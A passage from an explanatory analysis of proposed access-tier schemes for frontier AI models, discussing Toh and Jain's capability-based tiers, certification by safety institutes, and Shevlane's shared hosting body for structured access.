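A tutoring program rated 1 for everything except autonomy, where it scored 3, would therefore belong in the third tier. This stops a developer from getting a lower tier by calling a powerful system educational. It also makes the scheme very strict. Good safeguards can widen access within a tier, but they cannot lower the tier itself, which depends on capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so unless the regulator rated Fable with its safeguards switched on, both would probably end up in the third tier, and the public would lose a model that Anthropic had designed to be safe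 enough for general sale.

The scheme also limits how widely people may use a system. The limit never rises as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. But Toh and Jain don't say how high the limit should be, so two regulators could follow the formula and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

They would prefer independent evaluation bodies, specifically national AI safety institutes, to certify the tiers, because developers who rate themselves face no outside check and laws are slow and coarse. The events of June suggest that expertise is not enough. CAISI tested the models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. An institute would need legal independence to overrule a minister.

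Toh and Jain want an international standards body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical rules for the internet. The comparison leaves out that companies follow those rules because their devices may otherwise be unable to communicate with others. Access tiers lack this incentive, and a developer that ignores them may even gain customers. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish their models anyway, that weights leak, and that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands.

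Shevlane's proposed hosting body, a "GitHub for structured access", would separate deciding who gets access from selling it. Its experts would set standardised rules for each model and monitor whether users followed them. Smaller developers would benefit most. The National Deep Inference Fabric already hosts models for many researchers, but anyone can download those models, so it does not have to make difficult decisions about who can use them.

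The largest companies have less reason to join, because they already run their own services and would give up control of their most valuable property. A host that held weights from several of them would also be a very attractive target for thieves. Shevlane also suggests that a neutral third party could decide who gets access while developers keep the models. This would avoid both problems, but the third party would depend on developers to carry out its decisions. Either body would still have to obey the government of the country where it operates. If a directive like the one of 12 June covered every model a shared host held, many developers' customers could lose access on the same day.
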